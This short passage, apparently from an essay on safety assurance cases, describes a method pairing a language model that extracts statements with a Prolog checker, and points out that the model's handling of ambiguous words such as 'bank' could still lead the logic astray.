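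Rohlinger and colleagues describe a method that combines the two kinds of software. A language model extracts statements from the text of an assurance case, and a Prolog program checks the logic. This would remove much of the work of translation, which is part of the effort that Graydon wanted somebody to measure. But the language model would then have to decide whether two uses of a word have the same meaning. If it used "bank" for both the business and the riverside, Prolog would again conclude that the Desert Bank is beside a river.
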